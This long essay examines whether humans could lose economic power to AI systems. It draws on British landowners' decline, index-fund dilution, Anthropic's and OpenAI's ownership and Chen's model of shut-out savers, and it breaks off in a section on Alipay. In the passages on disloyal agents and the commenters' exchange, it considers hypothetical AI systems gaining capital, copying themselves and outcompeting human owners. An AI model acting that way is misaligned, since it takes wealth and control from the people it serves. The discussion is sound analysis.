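The 33% hurdle is a real obstacle, but it is high because technology is improving, and Albrecht's diagram holds technology fixed. The same progress that lowers the value of last year's chips lets a dollar buy more computing this year. If that continues, the return on new machines can keep exceeding the hurdle. Shortages of land or energy are a stronger reason for accumulation to stop. Trammell and Patel expect all income to go eventually to the owners of natural resources if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, though they think this may be a long way off. Landowners would then replace robot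 owners as the main customers.

Who does most of the consuming depends heavily on whether labor keeps a fifth of income or nothing. In the example above, households outside the top tenth accounted for 31% of consumption. Suppose instead that wages make up 20 of the 100 units, that these households receive all of them, and that they again spend 90% of their income. Their share of consumption rises to 57%, because they spend most of their income and the rich don't. In Albrecht's middle case, ordinary people would receive a much smaller share of total income than they do now, but they could still account for most consumption.

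Other economists doubt that substitution between capital and labor will become easy. The 2,419 estimates support their view, and Trammell and Patel rely on the same estimates in their case against Piketty. But the studies appeared between 1961 and 2017 and describe how firms used machines that needed people to run them, so they are poor evidence about machines that can do the whole job. Albrecht too finds it plausible that AI will make substitution easier, and has "no idea" what happens if AI can do everything that humans can. The main question is whether some important kind of work will continue to need people, which would keep wages rising as capital accumulated. Trammell raises one such possibility in a footnote, that new goods might slow or even block growth driven by capital alone, but thinks they are unlikely to do so permanently.

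The most important objection for human customers appears in a comment under the essay, by someone writing as a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. The commenter expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, partly because funds may miss new kinds of wealth, as Kulveit told Davidson, and partly because AI systems will know more than human investors. The commenter also questions whether human wants stay fixed. If culture reshapes what people want, their spending may no longer steer production toward what is good for them.

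The commenter mostly asserts the first of these claims and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. Whether AI systems can own anything also depends partly on law, which Trammell and Patel don't discuss. But their account of who ends up with most of the wealth gives the commenter some support. The winners are those who start out rich, save almost everything, invest for long-run growth and can bind themselves to keep doing so. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI systems may find it easier than humans to commit to a policy. An AI system that could own even a modest amount of property could meet every condition except the first better than a human family with living expenses.

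## British landowners during the Industrial Revolution

In 1700, a small group of landowners held much of Britain's wealth, dominated Parliament and lived on rent from tenant farmers. When the Industrial Revolution called for huge investments in factories, canals and railways, landowners seemed as well placed as anyone to make them. Yet newcomers with little property overtook them, and landowners became a minor force in the economy. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues from this case that humans could own everything when AI takes over most work and still lose most of the economy later, even if nobody breaks the law or uses force.

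Millidge thinks this decline could be comfortable. The heir to a country house today has medicines and transport that no eighteenth-century lord could buy, and most humans might likewise live far better than now while their share of the economy shrinks toward zero. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

### How owners can lose their place

Four of Millidge's reasons concern how much the old owners end up with. (A fifth is that owners often have little control over the managers who run their companies.)

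Capital changes form. In 1700 it was mostly farmland, which had stable, widely known yields. Industrial capital, such as mills, was riskier but often earned much more. It was also easier to expand than farmland, because the owner of a good mill could build ten more. Industrialists who started with far less could therefore overtake landowners. A large estate could be a handicap, because its owner had to sell or mortgage land to invest in businesses he didn't understand.

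Buying a small piece of everything would have protected a cautious landowner poorly, because most of the growth came from firms that did not exist yet, and many of their founders hardly needed outside money. A founder could borrow enough for one mill or mine, reinvest the profits in a second, and own a large business before any outsider had a chance to buy in. Millidge thinks today's index funds have the same weakness.

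Owners also cannot collect all the value that other people create on their property. Suppose a tenant farmer can make £100 a year from a field before rent. The landlord knows roughly what such fields yield and can set the rent close to £100. Then a manufacturer wants the field for a mill that will make £1,000 a year before rent. The landlord knows farming but not cotton, so he can't tell how much the manufacturer would pay, and a neighbor with a similar field would accept £120. The manufacturer pays about £120 and keeps £880. To get the whole £1,000, the landlord would need a monopoly on land and full knowledge of each tenant's business. Economists use the term "perfect price discrimination" for charging every customer the most they would pay. Millidge argues that even if human owners acted together as a monopoly, they would know too little about a fast-changing economy to charge independent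 AI systems this way. Those systems would keep some of the gains and invest them.

Finally, small losses compound. If 1% of the old owners' capital passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the old owners' share after n rounds is 0.99^n. The table compares this with a loss of 10% per round.

| Leak per round | Share left after 10 rounds | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
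| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

Faster growth doesn't help established owners keep their share, since it only shortens each round of growth. Millidge guesses that established owners capture less than half of new value, in the Industrial Revolution and today, but offers no data.

The result depends heavily on the size of the leak and on what it is a percentage of. Suppose instead that all capital doubles in each round and that newcomers take 1% of the gain on the old owners' property but none of the property itself. In the first round, the old owners' capital grows from 100 to 199 while the total grows from 100 to 200, so they keep 99.5%. After ten doublings, when the economy is about a thousand times larger, they still have 95%. If newcomers take half of the gain each time, the old owners' share falls below 6% over the same period, although they are 58 times as rich as when they started. On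 this reading, a leak of 1% is close to harmless, and Millidge's argument works only if the leak is closer to the unsupported guess of a half.

The calculation also assumes that newcomers reinvest as well as the old owners do. If they spend their gains on carriages and parties, the leak doesn't compound. It further assumes that no capital flows back to the old owners. If 1% of the old owners' capital still leaks away in each round, but 1% of the newcomers' capital returns, for example through marriages or taxes, the old owners' share settles at one half, where the two flows are equal.

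In Britain, the newcomers were also human, so wealth moved from some people to others and humans still owned all the capital. The same process could reduce the human share only if AI systems could keep property, or something that works like property.

### What happened to the land

Farmland fell from nearly 60% of Britain's national capital in 1700 to around 5% in 1914. Piketty's estimates, which Toche summarizes in the lecture notes *Chapter 3 -- The Metamorphoses of Capital*, put Britain's capital in 1700 at about seven years of national income, including four years' worth of farmland. By 1914, Britons owned foreign assets worth two years of national income, six times the value of all the farmland at home, so farmland was worth only about four months of income.

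The timing of land's decline is harder to establish because it depends on which prices are used. *Capital and Economic Growth in Britain, 1270-1870* (Broadberry and de Pleijt, 2021) calculates land's share of national wealth in two ways. At constant 1700 prices, the share fell from over 60% in the Middle Ages to less than half by 1650 and less than 15% by 1870. But landowners sold and rented at the prices of their own day, and land became more expensive because its supply could barely grow. At those prices, land's share rose in the early modern period and fell sharply only in the nineteenth century, as Britain began to import large amounts of food.

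Current prices are the better guide to what owners could buy. They suggest that landowners kept their economic position through the first decades of industrialization because land stayed scarce while other things became plentiful, which made it relatively expensive. Trammell gives much the same reason for how labor might keep its share. Land lost this advantage when ships made foreign fields a substitute for British ones. Owners of a scarce resource in an AI economy could likewise do well for a long time and then badly once someone finds a substitute.

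Urban land complicates the idea that capital moved from land to other things. In 2024, land made up £7.1 trillion of the United Kingdom's £13.1 trillion net worth, according to official statistics cited in *United Kingdom*, an overview of the movement to tax land values. In an earlier official estimate, households owned about two thirds of the land by value, much of it presumably under their homes. If the landowning class had kept every acre since 1700, it would now have more than half of the country's net worth. But individual landowners owned particular fields, and few could have known which ones would become Manchester. The dukes of Westminster were lucky enough to own the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, two of the most expensive districts in London. Millidge's point about buying a slice of everything therefore applies even within a single kind of capital.

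### What happened to the landowners

Landowners could also sell their land and buy other assets, so their wealth has to be measured separately from the value of land. Most of the evidence on their wealth comes from probate records, which give the value of what people leave when they die.

In *Unequal English Wealth since 1670*, Lindert (1986) combined samples of these records with other sources. Between 1740 and 1873, the average personal wealth of merchants and titled landowners grew much faster than that of everyone else, even without counting their real estate. Shopkeepers, craftsmen and small farmers gained too, but more slowly. Land's share of total wealth fell over the same period. Landowners were therefore pulling further ahead of most people in the same century when, on Millidge's account, industrialists were displacing them. Landowners' share of all wealth could still have fallen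 if there were many more rich merchants and manufacturers than before.

In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (2024), Bond and Morton found probate values for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers (lords whose titles pass down within a family) who died between 1858 and 2018. The peers' average personal wealth rose in real terms during the agricultural depression that began in the 1870s, which historians had usually treated as the start of the aristocracy's decline. Wealth rose even though some landowners' farm incomes fell by as much as half and farmland lost almost two thirds of its value between the late 1800s and the early 1900s. In an earlier paper, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), Bond and Morton separated the titles by age and found that holders of the older ones had also grown richer during the depression.

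Bond and Morton conclude that many peers must have moved money out of land before the depression. That is plausible, but the probate data support it less than they appear to. Legal settlements usually restricted what an heir could do with the main family estate, and Bond and Morton leave settled property out of their figures, partly because the records did not include it until 1926. If most of the land is missing, it isn't surprising that the totals don't follow land prices. They argue, correctly, that income from a settled estate would still have ended up in the heir's personal wealth, but savings from good years would have softened the effect of a later fall in rents on that wealth.

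Other evidence also suggests that old money could move into new industries. The historian David Cannadine, whom Bond and Morton cite, describes aristocrats moving into industry and mining. He says the richest began buying shares in a wide range of companies in the 1880s, helped by owning assets that were easier to sell than farmland. *Active Controllers or Wealthy Rentiers?* (2015) examines large shareholders in Victorian public companies and finds that many were wealthy gentlemen with neither a seat nor relatives on the board. A person could thus own a good part of an industrial company without knowing how to run one. The paper's summary does not give the number of these gentlemen who made their money from land.

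Landowners could raise their incomes by selling land and buying securities. The historian F. M. L. Thompson put the return on aristocratic land in the 1920s at 3% a year, when securities paid 7% or 8%. About a quarter of England's land probably changed hands between 1917 and 1921, and many of the sellers may have increased their incomes even though they owned less land.

The lesser landowners also seem to have coped. Bond and Morton report that Rothery studied 250 landed gentry families in three counties and found no significant fall in their probate wealth between 1870 and 1935.

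### Newcomers at the top

Some newcomers did overtake the old landed families, as Millidge says. After the mid-1880s, governments gave peerages to businessmen who were much wealthier than the older, landed peers. In 1916, the richest person in Britain was Sir John Ellerman, a businessman whom Rubinstein profiles in *Beyond the Dreams of Avarice*. Ellerman is only one person, so the wealth gap between the new and old peers is stronger evidence.

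These promotions also distort the averages, because a class that admits the people overtaking it can look rich while its original members fall behind. Bond and Morton found that the businessmen's money hid a fall in the peers' wealth between the world wars. A proper test of the compounding leak would follow a fixed set of families from 1760 and compare what all their descendants own with total national wealth. The peerage records don't allow this test, because they start in 1858 and mostly cover one heir per generation.

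Lists of the richest people are an even less reliable guide. Spear's, in *The Richest of the Rich*, describes a ranking of the 250 wealthiest people in Britain since 1066. Almost half owed their fortunes mainly to land and property, and only 18 made their money in the twentieth century. But the list ranks people by their share of national wealth, which favors medieval barons, who lived when the country had about a million people. Land still matters among today's rich, but it isn't dominant. Common Wealth's *Land* calculates that 20% of the wealth on the 2025 Sunday Times Rich List belonged to people whose sources of wealth included land or property.

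### Taxes, wars and the lasting loss of share

Peers as a group began to lose wealth after the First World War, well over a century after the first cotton mills. Bond and Morton sorted peers by the year they inherited their titles and found that the estates they left were smaller by nearly £10 million on average (in 2018 prices) starting with those who inherited around 1920. The top rate of inheritance tax doubled that year from 20% to 40%, and later reached 80%.

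Probate records probably overstate the drop. Higher taxes gave peers a reason to put money into trusts or give it away before they died, and the records include neither. The economist Neil Cummins estimates that since 1920 the richest 1% have hidden about 35% of their wealth at inheritance.

Much of the remaining decline happened to rich people in general. The richest 1% of Britons owned around 70% of all wealth in 1900 and less than 20% in the early 1980s. In real terms, the peers' estates moved almost one for one with the average wealth of this group. Relative to average income, the estates fell about 1.7% for every 1% fall in the group's share of wealth, so by that measure the peers held up slightly less well than the rich in general.

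This timing fits a decline caused by wars and taxes better than a steady loss of wealth to industrialists. It also makes politics more important than it is in Millidge's essay. The peers had ruled Britain through their control of the House of Lords, but they lost much of that power before Parliament imposed the heaviest taxes on their estates. Industrialization may have contributed to this loss of power by creating voters and parties that had no obligation to landowners. If so, the landowners' economic decline came partly from losing political power, and human owners could face the same danger even if they invested perfectly.

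The landowners' loss of wealth was mostly temporary. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, peers' average wealth at death fell from over £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million after the Second World War, then recovered to nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. The median peer was a millionaire throughout. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* confirms that estates are back at Victorian levels in real terms, but not relative to average incomes. A peer today can buy about as much as a Victorian peer could, from a far larger range of goods, but the economy has grown so much that the same spending has much less influence on what gets produced.

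### Rich heirs

One commenter under Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average, so the example supports the opposite conclusion. Another replied that very few of them are left. Nobles made up 7% or 8% of Spain's population in 1768 and around 0.5% of Sweden's in 1718. The second commenter estimated that landed rentiers (people who live on income from property) were 1% or more of Europe's population in the 18th century. If even a tenth of that share still lived this way in the United Kingdom, there would be about 68,000 of them, compared with the roughly 1,500 titled nobles the first commenter had in mind.

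That benchmark already allows for a steep decline, but the comparison is between a whole class of landowners and titled nobles alone. England and Scotland had only 322 peers in 1707, so the small number of titles today is not a sign that the nobility died out. Inheritance also kept the numbers down. A British title and the main estate usually went to one son, and his brothers and sisters had to live on much less, so many of their descendants dropped out of the class whatever the economy was doing. This is relevant to human owners because a family fortune can survive for centuries while most of the family's descendants get nothing from it.

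Bond and Morton's figures support the first commenter's point about the heirs' wealth. The figures include poor peers as well as rich ones, although about a quarter of the peers have no record, and some of those may have died with too little to need one. But Millidge already accepts that the old owners can stay rich, so the objection doesn't refute the claim about their share. It also gives no reassurance to people whose ancestors were the tenants.

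Another commenter pointed out that aristocrats acted as individuals. Many gained by investing in industry or becoming industrialists, so they had little reason to hold industry back for the sake of their class. Human owners could behave the same way, since each would profit from backing a successful AI-run business even if such businesses gradually reduced the human share of the economy.

### Loyal agents

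The most serious reply to Millidge is that landowners had to rely on people with interests of their own. A landowner who wanted to build a mill needed an engineer and a manager, and a talented manager could learn the trade, leave, and start a competing firm. Such founders could keep most of the profit because their skill was scarce and land was fairly plentiful.

The commenter who made this reply thinks humans would probably keep most of the capital if they had AI systems that were fully loyal to them and as capable as any others. It would be as if aristocrats with some percentage of the capital had also had the same percentage of the industrialists and workers, all devoted to making the aristocrats richer. The commenter thinks this would hold even if disloyal AI systems were legal, as long as nobody resorted to violence.

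Loyal agents would weaken all four of Millidge's reasons. They could move their owner's money out of declining kinds of capital and found new companies for the owner, who would not have to wait for a chance to buy in. They would know as much about a cotton mill as the manufacturer did, which would help the owner charge a rent closer to its true value. The leak would then be small, and the doubling example shows that a small leak might take less than a tenth of the owners' share while the economy grew a thousandfold.

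The reply depends on solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their users or developers intend, without making the systems less competitive. If loyal systems were even slightly worse investors than disloyal ones, the gap in wealth would compound, as it does between human fortunes. The systems would also have to be loyal to the owners rather than to the company that built them, just as a landowner needed a steward who did not work for the neighboring estate.

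Even perfect agents would not turn people without capital into owners. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that equally good AI investment advisers would make today's wealth inequality permanent, and Trammell and Patel expect that inequality to grow. On either view, a loyal agent would preserve a landowner's estate but would have nothing to invest for a tenant.

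## Index funds, OpenAI and Anthropic

Most savers have no loyal, expert agent to move their money into new industries. The closest substitute is a low-cost index fund, but Kulveit and Millidge warn that such funds may miss the new wealth when technology remakes the economy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are a good test of that warning, because each became worth hundreds of billions of dollars while the public could not buy its shares.

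### What an index fund leaves out

A typical index fund holds listed companies in proportion to their market value, which is the share price times the number of shares. If the whole stock market is worth $1,000, a saver with $10 in the fund owns 1% of every company in it.

The fund leaves out private companies, whose shares don't trade on an exchange, and companies that don't exist yet. Suppose a new business grows in private until it is worth $100 and then lists its shares, raising the value of the stock market from $1,000 to $1,100. The fund sells a little of each of its other holdings to buy the new shares. The saver still has $10, but this is now 0.91% of the market, and the saver would have to add another dollar to get back to 1%.

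The saver lost nothing when the new business listed. The saver's fraction of all companies, public and private, had already fallen to 0.91% while the business was growing. Total market value tends to grow faster than value per share because part of the growth comes from companies and shares that existing holders don't own.

In 2003, the investment writers William Bernstein and Robert Arnott put this gap at about two percentage points a year. At that pace, a saver who never adds money loses half of their fraction in 35 years. The gap narrows when companies use their profits to buy back and cancel their own shares, and a giant listing can widen it suddenly. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, or roughly 2% of all the stock American households owned early that year.

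Savers can keep their fraction of the economy by reinvesting, but then they have less to spend as customers. A $1 million portfolio that pays 3% in dividends brings in $30,000 a year. If its owner has to put 2% of the portfolio's value, or $20,000, into new shares to keep the same fraction, $10,000 is left to spend. An owner who spends the whole $30,000 may still grow richer as share prices rise, but will own a shrinking fraction of the economy.

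### What happens when a company sells new shares

Companies also dilute their owners by issuing shares. Suppose someone owns 26% of a company, and the company twice sells new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company. Each sale multiplies the holder's stake by 0.9, so it falls to 23.4% after the first sale and 21.1% after the second.

The holder need not be any poorer. If the company is worth $100 billion, each share is worth $1 billion. Selling 11.1 new shares at that price brings in $11.1 billion of cash, so the company is now worth $111.1 billion, and 23.4% of that is still $26 billion. In general,

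value per share after the sale = (V + n × P) ÷ (N + n)

where V is the company's value before the sale, N the number of old shares, n the number of new ones and P their price. If P is the fair price, V ÷ N, the value per share stays the same. If the company sells the new shares at half that price, it receives only $5.6 billion, and each share is worth $950 million afterward. The holder loses $1.3 billion, which goes to the buyers.

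When a company sells new shares at a fair price, its existing owners end up with a smaller part of a larger company. The human-owned fraction of capital stays the same if the buyers are people or companies that people own.

### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI started as a nonprofit. In 2025 it turned its business into a for-profit company and set up a separate charity, the OpenAI Foundation, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts the Foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%. Only the Foundation appoints the board, despite its slightly smaller stake. If OpenAI has since sold new shares and neither of the two bought any, both stakes will have shrunk, as in the example above.

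At the end of 2025, the Foundation held shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 of these holdings. The restructuring happened the same year, so this is a poor guide to what the Foundation will give later. But a stake can fund purchases only if the company pays dividends or the holder sells shares, and the Foundation's grants suggest it had received little cash from either by then.

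OpenAI filed confidential listing papers in June 2026 but had not finally decided when to list, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. At that point, the public could not buy its shares on an exchange.

### Anthropic's share sales

Anthropic raised money from other companies and private investors before selling shares to the public in November 2026. The first two rows of the table come from Fortune (2026), and the rest come from Anthropic's closing announcement (2026).

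| Date | Investment | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $5 billion and $10 billion committed | Microsoft and Nvidia |
| April 2026 | Up to $40 billion committed, $10 billion of it immediately | Google |
| May 2026 | $65 billion, at a company value of $965 billion | Private investors |
| November 2026 | $26.0 billion of nonvoting shares at $83 each | Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia |
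| November 2026 | $93.5 billion of Class A shares at $83 each | The public |

The two November sales diluted existing shareholders about as much as one round in the dilution example. Anthropic issued about 1.42 billion new shares. Share counts from an earlier version of the filing, given in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), imply that there were about 11.9 billion shares beforehand, so the new shares made up 10% to 11% of the enlarged company.

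Amazon's stake in Anthropic shrank more than Google's because only Google bought more shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports the stakes that Anthropic expected them to have after the sales. The share counts imply that Amazon's stake fell from about 16% to 14.7%, while Google's fell only from about 13.9% to 13.7%. Google spent about $10 billion to keep its stake nearly constant. An ordinary saver who wants to keep a fixed fraction of Anthropic also has to buy more shares, on a smaller scale, each time the company issues them.

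More dilution is already on the way. Anthropic's staff hold options on 1.77 billion shares and promises of another 1.07 billion. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake from 14.7% to 23.8% if it converted them all into shares, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic最新招股文件* (2026). That increase implies about 1.6 billion new shares. Adding all these to the outstanding shares gives around 17.8 billion, worth $1.47 trillion at $83 each. The additional shares probably explain most of the gap between the outstanding shares' $1.1 trillion value and the $1.5 trillion valuation in AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). If all these claims became shares, someone who owns 1% of the outstanding shares would own about 0.75%.

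Investors could read about these claims before they bought, so the price presumably allowed for them. But when staff use their options, value moves to them from other shareholders. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, reported in *SEC Form 4* (2026) that on November 27 he bought 830,000 shares at $1.299 each and sold them the same day at about $90 to $92 each. He made about $74 million before tax. The other shareholders gave up this value in exchange for his work, just as they pay for salaries.

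Those prices also give a rough check on whether Anthropic sold its new shares too cheaply. If $90 was the fair price on the day of the offering, the $7 discount cost the earlier owners less than 1% of their shares' value, because it applied to only about a tenth of the company. The fair price may have been lower, since $90 also reflects news from the following eight days.

Anthropic may issue many more shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that the company had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power and had $131 billion on hand before the offering. Revenue could cover much of the difference. If Anthropic instead raised $200 billion by selling shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, existing shareholders who bought none of the new shares would see their stakes shrink by 12%.

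### Who could buy, and when

US law generally requires a company to register its shares before offering them to the general public, and to publish its accounts and main risks. A company that skips registration usually sells only to "accredited investors", meaning institutions and well-off people. Individuals traditionally qualify with an income above $200,000 or wealth above $1 million, not counting their home. The rule is meant to protect people who could not afford to lose their money on a company they know little about, but it also keeps them from investing in the unregistered companies that succeed.

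Once a company is listed, anyone with a brokerage account can buy its shares, and index funds can add it. Anthropic planned to reserve 20% of its offering for individual buyers (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). If it kept to that share in the final, larger offering, individuals received about 1.7% of the company. Investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*), so many presumably got fewer than they wanted.

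Index funds may also have started with a small holding in Anthropic, because many indexes count only the shares that are free to trade and the public offering covered about 8% of the company. Index providers had changed some of their rules by then. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that investors would see new inclusion rules at work when SpaceX listed, which it did in June.

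By the time the public could buy, much of the gain had gone to others. Anthropic's value rose from $965 billion in May to $1.5 trillion in November. Excluding the $118 billion of new money it raised in the November sales, the gain was about 43% in less than six months. Early employees did far better. An option's exercise price normally matches the estimated value of a share on the day the company grants the option. If that was true of Rao's options, the value of a share rose about 64-fold between the grant and the listing.

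Index funds captured some of this because they already owned shares in Anthropic's and OpenAI's corporate investors. A fund with 1% of every listed company had 1% of Amazon and Google, which together own about 28% of Anthropic, and 1% of Microsoft, which owns about 27% of OpenAI. Its savers indirectly owned about 0.28% of Anthropic and 0.27% of OpenAI. By this measure, Kulveit's warning was largely right, because the funds had only a little over a quarter of the stake they would have had if both companies had been in the index from the start.

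An indirect claim also puts more companies between the saver and the income. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors all at once. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces, which charge fees, brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon can keep its share of Anthropic's profit for years, using it to pay for warehouses and data centers, before Amazon's shareholders can spend any of it.

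Commenters on Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argued about the rules on who may invest. One of Kulveit's co-authors, who had pointed out that most Americans and Canadians could not legally buy into the leading AI companies, asked whether this was caused by misaligned AI or was just a mostly unintended effect of consumer protection laws and of regulation that discourages companies from going public. If these rules are the cause, ordinary savers can miss the largest gains even when their AI advisers are perfectly loyal.

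A commenter objected that the rules restrict AI systems at least as much as humans. The co-author answered that a few AI systems might gain access by being part of a successful new company, and could then copy themselves and build on their advantage very quickly. The commenter did not see why these systems would expand faster than people with the same access and their own AI help. Davidson agreed that the winners would be the humans who are allowed to invest.

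Anthropic's history so far supports Davidson's view. The early gains went to founders, employees, large companies and private investors, not to AI systems. The co-author's scenario depends on an AI system being able to keep part of a company's gains for itself, and nothing in Anthropic's share structure provides for that.

### What a public shareholder can decide

A saver who buys Anthropic's shares gets a claim on its profits but almost no control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its listing, sets out five classes of shares.

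| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, other investors | Yes | One per share, at most 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
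| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Limited matters only |

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Anthropic's single Class F share. New issues cannot dilute it, and each founder could give away 98% of their other shares and still have a say in how it is voted. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, have no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together, and the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

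Anthropic warns buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. As a public benefit corporation, it must also by law balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of the people it affects. An ordinary shareholder does not decide what Anthropic builds, but one who dislikes its plans can sell the shares or stop paying for Claude. The ownership argument is about the influence people have as paying customers, and people who own no shares have it too.

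Some of the profits will go to charity. Each co-founder has about 240 million shares, worth $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. Anthropic has also put 847 million shares into its own public-benefit fund. Together these come to about a sixth of the outstanding shares. The people who run the charities will decide how to spend that income, and they may buy very different things from what households would have bought.

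### Chen's model of savers who are shut out

Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, asks how investors would behave if they expected AI to enrich owners whose shares they cannot buy. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a typical household receives a fraction α of everything that people consume, and a separate group of AI owners receives the rest. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. Total consumption then grows by a factor of 1 + η, but the household's fraction shrinks from α to φα, so

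household consumption after ÷ household consumption before = φ × (1 + η)

In Chen's main example, the singularity raises total consumption by 50% and halves the household's share of it. The household's consumption therefore falls by 25% (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). A household that had 70 of 100 units would have 52.5 of 150.

To protect itself, the household can buy listed AI stocks, but not the restricted equity that makes up much of what the AI owners have, such as founders' stakes and shares in private companies. Listed AI stocks pay 15% of all dividends at first and 32% after a singularity. Since the economy is also 50% larger by then, their dividends grow to 3.2 times the old level, while those of other stocks grow to 1.2 times. Households bid up the price of AI stocks because they pay best when the household has lost a quarter of its consumption and most needs the money.

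The table gives the price of each kind of stock as a multiple of its yearly dividend, assuming that a singularity never causes human extinction.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI stocks | Other stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

If a singularity has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the values in the 1% row change to 20.5 and 12.0, because insurance is worth less to people who may not survive to collect it.

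This insurance is expensive. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, $1,000 buys either AI stocks that pay about $38 a year or other stocks that pay about $75. After a singularity, the AI stocks would pay about $121 and the other stocks about $90. A saver who chooses AI stocks gives up about half of today's income to get about a third more than other stocks would pay if that disaster happened.

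Households as a group don't gain from the bidding. Chen sets their fraction after a singularity in advance, with the returns on their shares already included, so higher prices change what they pay for AI stocks but not what they consume afterward. The halving is an assumption, and the model can't be used to estimate how likely it is. The model does explain why people might pay a great deal for shares that only partly protect them.

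The evidence that they do so is thin. Since 2015, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500, which fits the model, but faster earnings growth may be part of the reason, according to Chen's paper. The rush for Anthropic's shares is equally ambiguous, because people who simply expected a profit would also have joined it.

AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen gave them an outline and a set of 25 tests, chose the best of five drafts, and corrected a few errors by hand. In a preface, Chen warns that one result is wrong as written. It says that households able to block AI development at some cost to themselves may do so even when a singularity would probably make them better off, because they cannot insure against the bad outcome. Chen notes that the result holds if the model leaves out extinction. In the paper's example, the good outcome is more than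 twice as likely as the bad one, and a very cautious household still gives up 1% of its consumption forever to prevent both. If it could buy the restricted shares, it would let development go ahead.

Chen credits the idea behind the model to Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012), who studied how innovation takes income from existing investors and workers. Much of that income goes to future innovators who have not yet entered the economy, so nobody can buy a share of it in advance. This is a harder problem than the rules on accredited investors, because a legislature could let everyone invest in private companies but could not let them buy shares in companies that nobody has thought of yet. British landowners in 1700 had the same problem with cotton mills, which had not been invented.

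If savers can't buy these shares in time, the state could tax the people who own them. Taxes waste some of what they raise, and Chen's model assumes that the wasted fraction rises with the tax rate. In one example, a singularity makes the economy ten times larger but cuts the household's share to a twentieth of its earlier level, so the household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption would leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even if more than a quarter of the revenue were wasted. That tax rate is fairly ordinary, but collecting it depends on a government that is still able and willing to tax the AI owners when they receive more than 96% of what the economy provides for consumption.

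## Alipay's transfer out of Alibaba

A claim on a company's profits, such as Anthropic's public shareholders have, is worth less if managers can move a profitable business out of the company. Between 2009 and 2011, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba moved its payment service, Alipay, to a firm controlled by Alibaba's chief executive, Jack Ma. Yahoo owned 43% of Alibaba in March 2011, according to Yahoo's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2011). The Japanese company SoftBank owned about 30%, going by its stake the following year (Taipei Times, 2012).

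### Ownership by contract

Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses, so foreigners often invest in them through contracts. An investor buys shares in a company registered outside China, for example in the Cayman Islands. That company owns a subsidiary in China, and the subsidiary signs contracts with a separate operating company, which has the licenses and legally belongs to Chinese citizens. The contracts typically give the subsidiary the operating company's profits and the right to vote the citizens' shares. Accountants call the operating company a variable interest entity and include its results in the group's accounts, although the foreign investors own none of it.

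Alibaba put Alipay into a structure of this kind and later ended the contracts. Most of the dates below come from the settlement papers in Yahoo's *Form 8-K* (2011), and the sale prices come from Marbridge Daily (2011).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2009 | Alibaba sells 70% of Alipay to Ma's firm for 167 million yuan |
| August 2010 | Alibaba sells the other 30% for 165 million yuan |
| Early 2011 | Ma's firm and an Alibaba subsidiary end the control contracts |
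| March 31, 2011 | Alibaba notifies Yahoo and SoftBank |
| May 10, 2011 | Yahoo tells its own shareholders |
| May 2011 | Alipay receives a payment license |
| July 29, 2011 | The companies sign a settlement |

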